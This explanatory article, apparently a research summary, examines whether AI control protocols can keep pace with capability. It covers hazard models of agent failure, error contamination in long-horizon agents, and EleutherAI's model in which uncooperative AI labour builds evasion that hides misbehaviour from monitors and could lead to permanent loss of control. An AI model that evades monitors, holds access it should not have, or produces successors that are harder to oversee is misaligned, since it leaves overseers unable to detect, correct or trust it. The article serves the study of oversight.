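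The same comparison works for averages over many tasks, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao lets the total hazard up to time *t* grow in proportion to *t*ᵏ, so that *k* is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a falling one and above 1 for a rising one. Then:

chance that two runs of length *t* both succeed = chance that one run of length 2¹ᐟᵏ × *t* succeeds

If the hazard is constant, the single run has to be twice as long. Among the strongest models in METR's two public data sets, the median was only about 1.3 times as long in the older set and 1.4 times as long in the newer one, which suggests that the hazard rises.

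However, the evidence for a rise is mixed. In the older data, the rise appeared in all five of the strongest models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer data, it appeared in three of the five models that allowed this comparison, and in none of the ten strongest when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. No model in either set showed a clear decline, but Zhao points out that a decline is still possible.

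Even a clear rise in *k* could occur either because errors build up during a task or because the difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

All of this concerns agents failing at their tasks, not subverting safeguards. An agent's hazard of making a mistake could rise while its hazard of defeating a monitor fell. But a developer could use the same approach by having a red team run several attacks, rather than one, against each of many protocols.

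### When one error makes the next more likely

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that errors make later failures more likely in ordinary tasks. In the study closest to a controlled experiment, researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's earlier output, and its later accuracy fell. In another, GPT-4's attempts to edit code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Task difficulty could explain part of the drop in the GPT-4 study, because hard tasks make both the first failure and later ones more likely.

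Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. Every run starts clean and has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step. Once contaminated, it has a 5% chance of failing at each step. If contaminated runs can't recover, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

The hazard changes over time even though these probabilities stay constant. It starts at zero, because a clean run can't fail immediately, and rises as more runs become contaminated. Without recovery, it reaches nearly 3% per step by step 100, but with recovery it levels off below 0.5%.

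For a control protocol, the contaminated state would correspond to a breach that has not yet caused serious harm, such as an AI holding a password it should not have. Detecting the breach helps only if the operators then remove it. In the task data, removal was the difficult step. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. An agent or a tool noticed something wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents often changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

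Restarting would not have fixed most of these failures either. Restoring the agents' state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restart would have repeated it. The researchers report checking only 11 of the runs by hand, and the sample contained only failures, so these numbers call for some caution. Still, OpenAI saw something similar in July, when clearing the messages did not remove the behaviour that had produced them.

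### Repairs against growing capability

Suppose repairs halve the hazard every year, while more capable models multiply it by 1.5. The hazard then shrinks by a quarter each year. If the hazard starts at 1%, the protocol has about a 96% chance of surviving forever. If new models instead multiply the hazard by 2.2, it grows by a tenth each year, and the chance of failure within 20 years is about 44%. The first year is equally safe in both cases, so a first year without failures would not show which case applied.

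Steady halving is also an optimistic assumption about repairs. If repairs bring diminishing returns, as in the debugging data, while growing capability keeps multiplying the hazard at a steady rate, the hazard will eventually rise. The defenders will then need better methods, not just more repairs of the same kind. More capable AI could help develop these methods, if it cooperates.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, has built a mathematical model of this race. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into two pools. Cooperative work improves oversight and produces successors that do the same, while uncooperative work produces successors that are harder to oversee. The model follows four main quantities:

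- the uncooperative share of AI labour, which starts at 5%
- human labour relative to AI labour, which starts at five to one and shrinks as AI labour grows
- the stock of known problems, some of them fixed and some not
- the stock of evasion, meaning everything that hides misbehaviour from monitors

Evasion grows when uncooperative AI deliberately develops it, and also when systems simply become larger and faster, which makes them harder to watch. The *fixed share*, *f*, is the number of fixed problems divided by the sum of known problems and evasion.

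Let *u* be the uncooperative share of AI labour, *L* the rate at which cooperative developers produce uncooperative AI by accident, and *r* how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. Once human labour is negligible:

new uncooperative work ≈ (1 − *f*) × [*L*(1 − *u*) + *ru*]

EleutherAI's central estimates are 6.2% for *L*, 1 for *r* and 28% for *f* at the start. With *u* at 5%, about 8% of the new work would be uncooperative, so the share would rise. In the model, today's large amount of human labour prevents this rise, because people's work leaks at the same rate but makes self-reproduction less important.

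Two feedback loops then work against each other. Uncooperative AI creates more evasion, which lowers the share of uncooperative work that gets fixed, so more of it survives. Cooperative AI builds better monitoring, which raises that share and turns some of the uncooperative work into cooperative work.

### What decides whether oversight keeps up

Under the central estimates, the uncooperative share levels off at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. It passes 10% when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal.

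Deliberate evasion is not the main cause. Setting it to zero in the equations still gives a long-run share of about 18%. If uncooperative work could not reproduce itself, however, accidental leakage alone would leave the share at about 5%. EleutherAI also calculates which single changes would keep it below 10%:

| What changes | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Accidental leakage | about half the central estimate |
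| Self-reproduction of uncooperative work | at least 30% less effective than that of cooperative work |
| Monitoring effort | about 3 times as much |
| Speed of fixing known problems | about 6 times as fast |

Fixing problems faster can't by itself bring the uncooperative share below about 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have observed. Starting with a lower share does not help in the long run either, because the model returns to the same level.

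The estimates behind these results are weak. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative AI is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative AI is at monitoring, but sees no strong reason why the ratio could not be ten. More importantly, the model treats all observed misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although most of today's is not. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%, which could change the forecast from dangerous to fairly comfortable.

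When EleutherAI varied the uncertain estimates at random, 35% of the simulated futures stayed below 10%. Letting leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate over time lowered that share to 20–29%. A temporary advantage for uncooperative AI can lead to a permanent loss of control, but one for oversight doesn't make control permanent.

Current data do not settle whether misbehaviour rates are falling faster than AI labour is growing. On a fixed set of tests in Anthropic's published reports, scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months, while EleutherAI estimates that AI labour doubles about every five months. The narrow lead these figures suggest for defenders is uncertain because newer tests tend to find more misbehaviour in the same models, which means the earlier scores missed part of the problem.

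The model also leaves out an important part of AI control, limits on what an AI can access. In the model, misbehaviour falls only after someone observes it, but access limits may prevent harm that nobody notices. The model is too pessimistic about a good protocol in this respect.

The model may be too optimistic about speed. It measures time by the growth of AI labour, so faster progress brings the same events sooner without changing the outcome. This assumption holds only if monitoring and repairs speed up too. At OpenAI, a warning from late May had not led to an adequate response by July. If people still need the same number of weeks to understand a warning while AI development accelerates, capability will grow more during each delay.

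In EleutherAI's simulations, observed misbehaviour gave operators only limited warning of danger. If it was no higher than today's at the point when AI labour equalled human labour, 60% of futures stayed below the 10% line, compared with 29% if it was higher. But every future that stayed below the line had a counterpart that crossed it with nearly the same observed record.
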